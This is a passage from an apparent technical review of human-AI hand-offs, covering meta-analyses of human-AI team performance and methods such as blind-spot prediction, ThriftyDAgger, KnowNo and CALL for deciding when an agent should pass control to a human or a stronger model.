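Training on human data can add a second source of overlap. An agent that learns to drive by imitating recordings is rewarded for reproducing what the drivers did, including their mistakes. If the drivers regularly turn without checking for cyclists, the agent will learn to do the same, and a test that scores its agreement with human drivers won't reveal the problem. The recordings will also lack situations that the drivers avoid. If they stay off roads with many trucks, the agent will have little chance to learn to handle trucks. The agent in the ambulance example learned in a simulator, so its gaps came from the simulator and had no particular reason to match the human's. Ramakrishnan and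 colleagues' 2019 method assumes that the human and the agent share no blind spots, which is easier to accept for an agent trained in a simulator than for one that imitates people.

Language models learn largely from human writing. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a model trained on medical text may pick up the rules of thumb that mislead clinicians. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and language models gave closely aligned answers to everyday reasoning problems. The people's errors were also fairly stable when they saw the problems again, so inattention alone doesn't explain them. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that language models make different types of error in proportions similar to people's.

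Two parties can make the same kind of error in different situations. A clinician may give too much weight to her first impression of a patient, while a model may give too much weight to whatever its prompt mentions first, so they may go wrong on different patients. The correlations of about 0.3 suggest that learning from people has not made the models' errors coincide with ours.

Working together can increase the overlap. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it answered after the clinician, but in 3 per cent when it answered first. Measuring the human and the agent separately may therefore underestimate the overlap when the agent sees what the human has just done.

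### Whether real pairs achieve complementarity

The largest body of evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Differences are given as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so they did not achieve complementarity.

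Results varied widely around the average. When the human was better than the AI, the combination outperformed the human alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Combining them led to a loss of 0.27 on tasks where people chose among set options and a gain of 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as text or images, although the data were too sparse to distinguish this gain from zero.

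One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each. People classified 81 per cent of bird photographs correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

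Newer AI has not clearly changed the overall picture. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, a possible sign that the losses were disappearing. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up covering only generative AI, again found that pairs did better than humans alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better party alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on 171 results from 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without outliers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

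Some pairs do perform better than either the human or the AI alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with recommendations from a language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10 per cent above the 0.484 of the better of the human-only and AI-only arrangements.

Most of these experiments tested advice rather than hand-offs. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That input can lead people to make mistakes they would have avoided alone. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe their study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses assessed intensive-care patients. Nurses easily handled some cases that the AI struggled with, so the two looked complementary when tested separately. But participants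 did 96 to 120 per cent worse when they saw the AI's most misleading predictions than when they worked without AI.

A hand-off can avoid this kind of harm because a driver who takes over near an ambulance does not have to hear the agent's opinion of it first. But hand-offs bring difficulties that most advice experiments leave out, such as having to take control of a moving car at short notice. The average loss in these experiments is therefore weak evidence for or against hand-offs.

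### Poor allocation or too little to gain

A common explanation for the discouraging averages is that the pairs had complementary abilities but divided the work badly. There is good evidence that people do use AI badly. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, describes two of his experiments. In one, fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that was 95 per cent sure of its answer, and did worse in those cases than the AI alone. In the other, the AI outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, but seeing its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. They became more accurate when it was confident and less accurate when it was unsure. They also treated its assessment as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

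A pair can do worse than a strong AI alone because the human fails to follow it, whether or not she has anything to add. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group. Leaving the cases to the model would have removed the pairs' shortfall, but complementarity would also have required the physicians to be right about some things the model got wrong, and someone to know which things those were.

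Better support for the reply comes from studies in which the participants don't control the allocation. Zöller and colleagues used a fixed formula to merge the ranked diagnoses of one physician and one model, without letting the two interact, and the result was more accurate than either alone. This shows that a simple rule could extract useful information from the physicians' answers, although merging lists is not a hand-off. Tests closer to a hand-off are scarce. Only 3 of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a large gain or a substantial loss. In the 2026 follow-up, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to the stronger party, but the researchers tested many such factors without correcting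 for multiple comparisons and call the finding exploratory.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found only 10 with conditions in which participants were told whether their answers had been right. When the AI explained its answers, combinations scored 0.31 below the better of the human or AI alone without this feedback and 0.30 above with it, although the second figure was uncertain. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast.

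Poor allocation therefore probably explains much of the average loss, but not every failure. In the rare-disease cases, better allocation could not have helped. Steyvers and colleagues also found that human–machine pairs, combined by a statistical rule that used both parties' confidence, beat both pairs of humans and pairs of machines only when the human and the machine were about equally accurate. If their errors had been less correlated, the pairs could have won with a larger difference in accuracy.

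Designers can also try to reduce the overlap. Moehring suggests training AI to focus on information that people are not already using, even if the AI is then less accurate than it could be. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best delegate can be a better teammate than the best standalone agent by an arbitrarily wide margin.

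## Predicting when the agent will err

The earlier example assumed a detector that caught 80 per cent of the agent's blind spots. A real detector needs a signal that is available before the agent acts and that rises where the agent is likely to be wrong. Designers have tried the agent's own uncertainty, estimates of how likely it is to fail, and labels from a helper who knows the task.

### Why an agent's confidence can mislead

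A common way to measure an agent's uncertainty is to train several copies of its policy on different random samples of the same data and compare their actions. The copies tend to disagree in situations unlike anything in the data, because their training didn't determine how to act there. Researchers therefore use this disagreement as a measure of *novelty*.

Suppose an ambulance is behind the car. If the sensors return the same input for an ambulance as for a van, every copy acts as it would for a van, and the copies disagree no more than on an ordinary road. If the sensors do register the flashing lights, the result is harder to predict, because the simulator had no flashing lights and so training did not determine how each copy responds to them. The copies may disagree, which would raise an alarm, or they may all respond so weakly that every copy keeps the car in its lane.

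Uncertainty can also fall after an agent has failed. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a two-armed robot handling cables. The robot's uncertainty rose rapidly when it began to unplug a cable that was already plugged in. It then dropped the cable, and its uncertainty returned to normal once the cable was out of the cameras' view. The grippers were empty, as they had been before the trouble started, so the scene looked familiar. A rule that checked uncertainty only then would have left the robot in control despite the failure.

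*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found a mismatch between uncertainty estimates and the moments when a supervisor takes over in simulated driving. This is partly because designers usually fix the alarm threshold in advance, while the agent's policy keeps changing as it learns.

### Learning the blind spots from a helper

In their 2018 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues collected a limited number of labels from a helper and trained a separate program to predict how likely each state is to be a blind spot. They did not use the agent's confidence.

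This method assumes a nearly perfect helper, which in the experiments was a program that had learned the real task. The blind spots also have to correlate with something the agent can observe. In Catcher, the agent cannot tell bad fruit from good, but bad fruit falls only in the right half of the screen, so the predictor can learn to raise more alarms there.

Each label is a 1 if the agent's action seems unacceptable and a 0 otherwise. The researchers compared five ways of getting labels:

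- With random judgements, the helper picks states at random and says whether the agent's action is acceptable in each.
- With random comparisons, the helper only shows its own action in those states, and any difference from the agent's action counts as a 1.
- With demonstrations, the helper performs the whole task, and again any difference counts as a 1.
- With reviewed demonstrations, the helper goes back over the differences and says which of the agent's actions would have been acceptable after all.
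- With corrections, the agent performs the task and the helper interrupts if an action is unacceptable. Silence counts as a 0.

All of these labels are noisy. The same "vehicle close behind" state may get a 0 when the vehicle is a van and a 1 when it is an ambulance. Comparisons and unreviewed demonstrations add more noise because the agent's action can differ from the helper's without being wrong. If the helper moves left where the agent would have stayed, the state gets a 1 even though both actions may be fine. This happens more often with a lenient helper, who accepts many actions besides the best one.

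The researchers combined the labels with the 1979 Dawid-Skene algorithm, which estimates three things together: which states are blind spots, what share of all states they make up, and how often each kind of state produces each label. The algorithm starts by averaging the labels in each state, uses the result to estimate the error rates, uses those rates to re-estimate the states, and repeats until the estimates settle. If the helper judges actions directly, a safe state can never produce a 1, so the researchers added that constraint to the algorithm.

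An invented example shows why this can be better than a majority vote. Suppose a fifth of all states are blind spots, and that a blind spot produces a 1 in 30 per cent of observations and a safe state in 5 per cent. For a state with two 1s in six observations, the odds of a blind spot are

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left(\frac{0.30}{0.05}\right)^2\times\left(\frac{0.70}{0.95}\right)^4\approx 2.65$$

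or a probability of about 73 per cent. A majority vote would call the state safe.

The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to extend these estimates to states nobody had labelled. Because blind spots are rare, a forest could be right most of the time by classifying every state as safe. To prevent this, they repeated the blind-spot examples until these were as common as the safe ones. This makes the forest overestimate how likely a blind spot is, so they used a held-out 30 per cent of the data to set an alarm threshold at which the share of alarms matched the share of blind spots in the training data. When the predictor raises an alarm, the agent asks the helper for the best action, takes it, and carries on.

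The table gives the results in Catcher for states that were not in the helper's feedback. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of blind spots that the alarms catch. A perfect predictor scores 1.

| Feedback | F1, strict helper | F1, lenient helper |
|---|---|---|
| Random judgements | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random comparisons | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 |
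| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

Feedback on random states did best by far, but dropping a person into random moments of a drive is hardly practical. Realistic feedback comes from someone performing the task, so the states it covers depend on who that is. A helper who plays well moves away from bad fruit early, so the demonstrations contain few states close to the fruit, where the agent's worst errors occur. With corrections, the agent plays and gets close to the fruit before a lenient helper steps in, so the predictor learns from states the agent will actually reach. Better aggregation could not make up for missing states. Dawid-Skene clearly beat majority voting on random comparisons, but only matched it on demonstrations from a lenient helper.

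### When better labels made the agent worse

The researchers also tested how much reward the agent earned when it used the predictor to decide when to ask. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. The real task has both copper and steel pipes, which the agent cannot tell apart. It should fly high near steel pipes, but flying high near certain copper ones carries a penalty of 100.

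| When the agent asks | Reward, strict helper | Steps with a question | Reward, lenient helper | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| After demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| After reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| After corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

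With a lenient helper, corrections recovered 58 per cent of the difference between never asking and always asking, although the agent asked at only 14 per cent of steps. Reviewed demonstrations did worse than never asking, even though the review had removed false labels.

The helper's demonstrations showed the bird flying low towards a copper pipe. In the first few states the agent would have flown higher, which was still harmless at that point. A lenient helper accepted that action, so the review marked those states as safe. The dangerous states came later on the high path, which the demonstrations never covered. The predictor therefore learned that the approach was safe but nothing about the danger beyond it, and the agent rarely asked for help and flew high. Without the review, the early states stayed wrongly marked as unsafe, so the agent asked for help in them and the helper steered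 it low before it reached danger. The problem disappeared with a strict helper, because a strict helper rejected the early actions too.

This explains why the agent failed, but not why it scored lower than an agent that never asked. The rewards are given without margins of error, so that difference may be due to chance. It is also unclear how much of the gain from corrections came from asking at the right moments, because the researchers did not test an agent that asked at random in 14 per cent of steps.

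The labels that described individual actions most accurately produced the worst hand-off policy, so a designer who checked only the labels' accuracy would have picked the wrong method.

### Novelty and risk

Another group of methods doesn't require labelled blind spots. These methods come from imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying a human supervisor. In the five that *DISEIL* (2026) describes, the robot acts until a signal crosses a threshold, then the human takes over and the robot learns from what she does. The methods differ only in the signal. For instance, SafeDAgger predicts when the robot is about to deviate from the human, and EnsembleDAgger combines disagreement among copies of the policy with a measure of that deviation.

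In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argued that novelty is not enough, because some familiar situations are difficult. A robot that has often threaded a ring over a peg may still jam it. They added a measure of *risk*. A learned Q-value $\hat{Q}_G$ estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action $\pi_r(s)$ now and follows its own policy afterwards, and risk is what remains:

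$$\text{Risk}(s)=1-\hat{Q}_G(s,\pi_r(s))$$

The robot hands control to the human if novelty exceeds a threshold $\delta_h$ or risk exceeds a threshold $\beta_h$. The human keeps control until her action and the robot's nearly agree and the risk falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds prevents control from repeatedly switching between them.

The designer chooses only how often the robot should call the human. For a rate of 1 per cent, each threshold, for novelty and for risk, is set so that 1 per cent of the states visited so far exceed it. In a simulated test the results were close to that target, with novelty triggering a hand-off in 1.15 per cent of steps and risk in 0.79 per cent. But the rate reflects how much time the human has, which may not match how much help the robot needs. If the robot gets into trouble more often, the threshold for "risky"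 rises.

In that test, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, it succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for a robot trained with the human deciding when to take over, and 49 for robots trained with a rule that left out either novelty or risk. With hand-offs still available, it succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, compared with 12 without novelty and 18 without risk. Each version had trained with its own rule, so these last figures reflect the robots' skill as well as the timing of hand-offs.

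Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with the best earlier trigger. They also completed 5.1 when participants watched the robots instead of playing and decided for themselves when to step in. So an automatic trigger can work better than human judgement when one person supervises several robots, although ten participants are too few to estimate by how much.

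The method's weakness is that it needs good estimates. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about both novelty and risk. The risk estimate also averages over states that look the same. If one vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance and the agent fails only with ambulances, the estimated risk of "vehicle close behind" is about 0.1 per cent. That is a fair estimate of how often the agent will fail in that state, but it is too low to trigger a hand-off unless the threshold accounts for how bad the failure is.

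More recent methods use different signals to decide when to hand over control. In *Reward-DAgger* (2026), the decision depends on a general-purpose model's score of the robot's progress, not on the policy's own uncertainty. *LM-X* (2026) uses sudden rises in uncertainty instead of its level. With the alarm set to go off in 10 per cent of successful runs, pretraining the model lengthened the average warning before a failure from 0.93 to 1.54 seconds. The paper does not treat this uncertainty as a probability of failure, so a designer could not use it directly to calculate expected loss. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a separate model to recognise when the robot needs help from how its policy's uncertainty changes over time. This worked most reliably with detailed labels, so it combines the agent's internal signals with the kind of outside supervision that the 2018 method used.

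Simpler triggers depend only on the agent's behaviour, such as repeating itself. In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) had a monitor hand a software task to a person if the agent repeated the same call too often or took too long. The success rate rose from 75.78 to 83.56 per cent, but the hand-offs can't account for the improvement, because the monitor made only 3 in 517 runs and only one of those 3 runs succeeded. Runs without the monitor took about 10 microseconds on average, too little time for a language model to do anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about real agents.

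### KnowNo and the conformal guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. Language models are often confidently wrong, so KnowNo uses past cases to work out how confident the model must be for the robot to act without asking for help.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. In KnowNo, a language model lists four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. KnowNo keeps every option whose confidence is high enough. If one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the human to choose the next action.

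The cut-off comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for turning a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. The designers collect $N$ scenarios with known correct answers and score each one as 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. If they accept a failure rate of $\varepsilon$, they set $\hat{q}$ to the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$-th smallest score. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat{q}$.

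With nine scenarios and an accepted failure rate of 20 per cent, for example, $\hat{q}$ is the eighth smallest score. If that is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a confidence of 0.3 or more. With confidences of 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it would keep both options and ask, but with 0.80 and 0.10 it would keep only the plastic bowl and act.

For a new scenario from the same source, the set then contains the correct option with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$:

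$$P(y\in C(x))\ \geq\ 1-\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the scenario, $y$ the correct option and $C(x)$ the set. The guarantee holds however bad the model's confidences are. A worse model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often. In one test, Google's PaLM-2L needed help in 67 per cent of cases and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 86 per cent, and both chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct step.

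The guarantee holds only if the calibration scenarios come from the same distribution as the real ones. If they contain no ambulances, it doesn't apply to roads that do. Even if they do contain ambulances, the guarantee is an average over all scenarios, so it can hold despite a blind spot. Suppose 1 per cent of scenarios involve an ambulance, and the sets contain the right action in 95 per cent of the others but never with an ambulance. Overall coverage is still about 94 per cent, which satisfies a 90 per cent guarantee.

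The guarantee also assumes that the human always answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes every relevant object, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. On a real kitchen robot with a target of 85 per cent, the plan was right 87 per cent of the time, but the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. Most of KnowNo's tests involved ambiguous instructions, which are a reasonable source of uncertainty, so they are weaker evidence about cases where a model fails to detect that something is missing.

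Later researchers have kept conformal prediction and worked on the confidence scores it uses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) notes that poor-quality scores lead to large prediction sets and a robot that asks too often. It has the model first guess what the person might want and then judge each action against those guesses, which reduced requests. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) applies conformal sets to vision, so that a robot confirms candidate objects with its user until it finds the right one. *INSIGHT*, however, found conformal prediction useful mainly as a diagnostic baseline for policies that act over many steps.

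### When the helper is another machine

In two studies from 2026, a small robot policy could call a stronger general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because the helper is a model that is always available, these studies test the trigger for calling it, but not whether a person would respond in time or act well.

In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation*, Sun, Li and Tian (2026) added a small network called CALL to π0.5, a policy that controls a robot arm from images and instructions. To train CALL, they let π0.5 continue several times from each of thousands of saved simulator states and counted how often it succeeded. If it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, CALL learned a help score of 0.7 for that state. Control passes to Astra if at least four of the last five scores exceed a threshold, or if one exceeds a higher threshold.

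In 200 simulated episodes, π0.5 succeeded in 95.5 per cent alone and 97.5 per cent with CALL, a difference of four episodes that could easily be chance. All 139 episodes without a call succeeded, so the trigger missed no failures, but it raised many false alarms. It called Astra in 61 episodes, and in 48 of those Astra gave control straight back. When the researchers let π0.5 continue alone from the states where CALL had first called Astra, it succeeded in 78 per cent of trials. On one group of tasks the figure was 96 per cent, and the researchers suspect that CALL's training data contained too many failures. Astra took 12.44 per cent of all steps. The abstract's figure of 5.49 per cent leaves out the group of tasks on which Astra did the most.

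Astra's help also achieved less than the overall result suggests. Astra acted in 13 episodes, and 8 of them succeeded. Starting from the states just before Astra acted, π0.5 alone succeeded in 51 per cent of trials, so it would have completed six or seven of the 13 anyway. A good trigger for handing over control gains little if the helper is not much better than the original agent in the situations that set it off.

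*Next-Manip* (Liu, Ye et al., 2026) used a pair with more distinct strengths. Astra can reason about a task but handles fine movements poorly, while the policy moves well but struggles with tasks beyond its learned skills. A cheaper language model, GPT-6 Luna, repeatedly classifies what the situation requires. The policy handles routine and precise movements, and Astra handles reasoning, visible errors, repeated failures and any task on which the policy stalls.

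On 12 simulated tasks, this arrangement succeeded in 59.58 per cent of trials. Replacing the classifier with a coin toss reduced success to 30 per cent, which is good evidence that the timing of hand-offs mattered and not just the presence of a second party. Astra alone, given the same worked example of each task, succeeded in 43.33 per cent of trials. Letting Astra decide who should act gave 61.67 per cent, about the same as the classifier but at much greater cost. These three comparisons used only 5 trials per task, against 20 for the main result, so they are less certain.

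Part of the gain came from choosing the right party for a whole task. On three tasks Astra took more than 95 per cent of the steps. Picking the party with the better published score on each task would give about 44 per cent success, although the published scores for Astra come from a version that had no worked example. On real robots, adding Astra and the classifier raised success on four tasks from 28.75 to 77.50 per cent, but the researchers did not test Astra alone there.

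False alarms can make the pair do worse than the policy alone. On a task labelled "Kong", the policy alone succeeded in 76 per cent of trials and Astra alone never succeeded. The classifier still gave Astra control for 40 per cent of the steps, and the pair succeeded in only 45 per cent of trials.

### Which blind spots each signal can reveal

Whether a signal predicts an error depends on why the agent is about to err. The table compares three cases: the sensors return the same input for an ambulance as for a van, the sensors register the ambulance but the agent ignores it, and the agent understands the situation but often fails at it, as with a difficult merge.

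| Signal | Sensors cannot distinguish it | Agent ignores it | Familiar but difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence or disagreement | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Risk learned from outcomes | Only as an average over ambulances and vans | Yes, if the data include ambulances | Yes |
| Labels from a helper | Yes, but the alarm covers vans too | Yes, if the labels cover ambulances | Yes, if the errors recur in similar states |
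| Conformal sets | Only if the scores happen to be low | Only if the scores happen to be low | Often |

Confidence and disagreement are the easiest signals to obtain because they need no record of the agent's failures. They are most useful in plainly new situations, such as a snow-covered road. Risk and labels can reveal failures in situations that look familiar, but only if someone has already seen such failures. These are hard to collect for rare and dangerous events, and the FlappyBird results show that watching an expert who avoids such events is not enough. CALL avoided this problem by starting from saved states in a simulator, but if the simulator had contained no ambulances, CALL would have had the same blind spot as the agent.

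Labels also depend on what the helper can see. If she does not recognise ambulances either, she will accept the agent's decision to stay in lane, and the predictor will learn that the road is safe.

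## Predicting both parties' blind spots and choosing who acts

In their 2019 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues dropped the 2018 assumption of a nearly perfect helper. The human now has blind spots and also makes random mistakes, so the method has to predict the human's failures as well as the agent's, before either has acted in the full real world. They contrast this with a 2016 approach by Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, which managed hand-offs between a human and an agent but needed perfectly known models of both.

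### Three worlds and what the method assumes

In the driving example, the agent trains in a simulator with cars and trucks, the human demonstrates in a demo world with cars and ambulances, and the two share control in the real world, which has all three types of vehicle.

The researchers assume that the agent acts optimally in the simulator, so the method can judge the human against it. If she would do something much worse than the agent in a simulated state, she is in error. The researchers also assume that all the agent's errors outside the simulator come from features it learned to ignore.

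The method uses only a limited record of the states the human met and the actions she took, not what she noticed or why she acted. It assumes that some of the features in the agent's sensor data can roughly explain her actions. If she moves over because she hears a siren and the car has no microphone, the method can explain her behaviour only through something that accompanies the siren, such as flashing lights.

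There is no reward signal outside the simulator. The demonstrations may show that the human moved right, but they include no score for comparing that with staying in lane. So when the human and the agent would act differently, the method has to infer which of them is wrong.

### Step 1: finding the features the agent ignores

The method uses the human's behaviour to work out which differences between the simulator and real roads matter for driving, because many don't. If trees are green in the simulator and red on real roads, for example, every real road looks new. A rule that handed control to the human whenever a situation differed from the simulator would then make the human drive all the time.

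It does so with *behaviour cloning*, training a program to predict a person's action from the state. The researchers used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight for each action and turns the weighted sums into probabilities. They estimated that the human uses the features with non-zero weights. For example, ambulance features get non-zero weights because she acts differently near ambulances, while tree colour gets a weight of zero if it doesn't help predict her actions.

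Some of these features may only duplicate what the agent already knows. For example, the clone may predict the human's braking from a camera's car detector, while the agent measures the distance to the car ahead with a proximity sensor. If the method counted the camera feature as missing, it might treat ordinary traffic as one of the agent's blind spots.

A greedy elimination removes such duplicates:

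1. Put together the features the agent uses and those the human seems to use, and measure how accurately they predict the demonstrations.
2. Remove each human-only feature in turn, retrain the model and measure its accuracy again.
3. If the best of these reduced models is no less accurate than the original, discard the feature it left out. Choose at random between ties.
4. Repeat until every further removal lowers the accuracy.

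Suppose the full set of features predicts 90 per cent of the human's actions. Accuracy stays at 90 per cent without the camera's car detector, so the method drops that feature, but it falls to 82 per cent without the ambulance features, so the method keeps them. The remaining features are the *missing features*, which the human uses and the agent ignores.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that removing features one at a time can discard some that matter only as a group, although in their experiments enough features remained for good performance. The method may also discard rare features. If an ambulance appears in only one of 500 recorded decisions, removing the ambulance features can change the accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points at most, which is hard to distinguish from noise in a small sample.

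### Step 2: turning disagreements into labels

The method next labels each recorded state as safe or as a blind spot, separately for the agent and the human. For simulator states, it uses the clone to predict what the human would do and compares the Q-values of the two actions:

$$\Delta Q(s)=Q^{\pi_a}(s,\pi_a(\phi(s)))-Q^{\pi_a}(s,\hat{\pi}_h(\phi(s)))$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_h$ is the cloned human policy, and the other symbols are as defined earlier. If the gap exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, the state is labeled a blind spot for the human. Suppose a slow truck is ahead, moving left is worth 2, and staying behind the truck is worth −15. If the clone predicts that the human would stay, the gap is 17, so with a threshold of 5 the state is labeled a blind spot. Every simulator state is labeled safe for the agent, because the agent is assumed to be optimal there.

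However, the clone's predictions in these states are guesses, because the demonstrations contain no trucks. It predicts roughly what the human would do if the truck weren't there. This suits the experiments, where the "human" was a program that had learned in a world without the situations it later failed in. But a real driver who avoids trucks because they make her uneasy may still brake behind one, and the method would treat her as unable to because she never demonstrated it.

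For demonstration states, the simulator's Q-values are no longer reliable, so the method only checks whether the agent's action and the human's predicted action differ. If they do, it checks whether any missing feature is active, meaning that its value is 1. The labels are then as follows:

| Recorded state | Agent's label | Human's label |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, her predicted action is about as good as the agent's | Safe | Safe |
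| Simulator, her predicted action is much worse | Safe | Blind spot |
| Demonstration, actions match | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstration, actions differ and a missing feature is active | Blind spot | Safe |
| Demonstration, actions differ and no missing feature is active | Safe | Blind spot |

In the last row, an unexplained mismatch counts against the human because the agent is assumed to err only where it ignores an important feature. If no such feature is active, the agent should be acting correctly, so the human most likely made a mistake.

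The label is also useful when her mistakes follow no pattern. A program trained on scattered blind-spot labels will predict a somewhat higher chance of human error in most places. On an ordinary road, it might estimate a 1 per cent chance that the agent has a blind spot and a 15 per cent chance that the human does, so the agent would have control. Near an ambulance, the estimate might be 90 per cent for the agent and still 15 per cent for the human, so she would take over.

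These labels can be wrong in both directions. If an ambulance is two lanes away and the human makes an unrelated slip, the ambulance feature is active, so the mismatch counts against the agent. Some slips may also go unlabeled, because the paper's formula compares the agent's action with the clone's instead of the recorded one. A clone trained on many demonstrations averages out an isolated slip, so no mismatch appears.

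### Estimating how common each blind spot is

Simulator data are easy to generate and demonstrations are scarce, so pooling the two would distort the proportions of human and agent blind spots. For example, a pool might contain 10,000 simulator states, of which 25 per cent are human blind spots, and 500 demonstration states, of which 40 per cent are agent blind spots. If no demonstration state has a blind-spot label for the human, about 24 per cent of the pool would be human blind spots and only 2 per cent agent blind spots. A program trained on this pool would rarely hand control to the human.

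To correct this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate what share of the real world consists of agent blind spots ($\alpha_a$), human blind spots ($\alpha_h$) and states that are safe for both ($\alpha_n$). They assume that the simulator contains only human blind spots and states safe for both, and that the demo world contains only agent blind spots and states safe for both. They also assume that the ratio of blind spots to safe states within each of these worlds is realistic. With the percentages above,

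$$\frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h+\alpha_n}=0.25,\qquad \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a+\alpha_n}=0.40,\qquad \alpha_a+\alpha_h+\alpha_n=1$$

The first equation gives $\alpha_h=\tfrac{1}{3}\alpha_n$, and the second gives $\alpha_a=\tfrac{2}{3}\alpha_n$. Substituting these into the third gives $2\alpha_n=1$, so half of all real states are safe for both parties, a third are agent blind spots, and a sixth are human blind spots.

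We can check this with an example of 12 real states, of which 6 are safe for both the human and the agent, 4 are agent blind spots and 2 are human blind spots. The simulator lacks the 4 agent blind spots, so 2 of its 8 states (25 per cent) are human blind spots. The demo world lacks the 2 human blind spots, so 4 of its 10 states (40 per cent) are agent blind spots.

The estimate depends on the assumption that each world's ratio is realistic. If the human recorded her demonstrations beside a hospital, ambulances might be behind her in 40 per cent of the recorded states when the realistic figure was 5 per cent. With 5 per cent in the second equation, agent blind spots would make up about 4 per cent of the real world, but the method would estimate 33 per cent. Its training data would then contain far too many agent blind spots, and the resulting policy would probably hand control to the human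 too often.

### The two predictors and the hand-off rule

The researchers repeat examples in the training data until the labels match the estimated shares. They then train two random forests, one to predict the agent's blind spots and one to predict the human's. Both take as input the features the agent already used plus the missing ones from Step 1. For any state, the first forest returns a probability $p_a$ that it is a blind spot for the agent, and the second returns a probability $p_h$ that it is one for the human. In the real world, the program computes both at every step and applies this rule:

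$$\text{the agent acts if } p_a\le p_h,\ \text{and otherwise the human acts}$$

Near an ambulance, the probability of a blind spot might be 0.85 for the agent and 0.10 for the human, so the human drives. Near a truck, the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.80, so the agent drives. On an empty road, both might be 0.02, and the agent drives because ties go to the agent.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose this rule as a simple way to test their predictors. They mention alternatives, such as letting the agent act whenever it can or keeping the number of hand-offs low. The rule doesn't account for how much harm an error would do or for the downsides of the hand-off itself.

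The researchers predict where the agent fails instead of teaching it the right action for every state, because learning the right actions can take much more data. The agent may also be unable to represent the right policy. A few dozen demonstrations might be enough to show that the agent goes wrong near ambulances, but not enough to teach it how to make way for one in every kind of traffic.

### Tests in Catcher and on a simulated highway

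The researchers tested the method in Catcher and the three-lane driving simulation, both described earlier. In Catcher, 20 texture features differ between the simulator and the real world but don't affect the right move. The same is true of the 20 tree features in the driving test.

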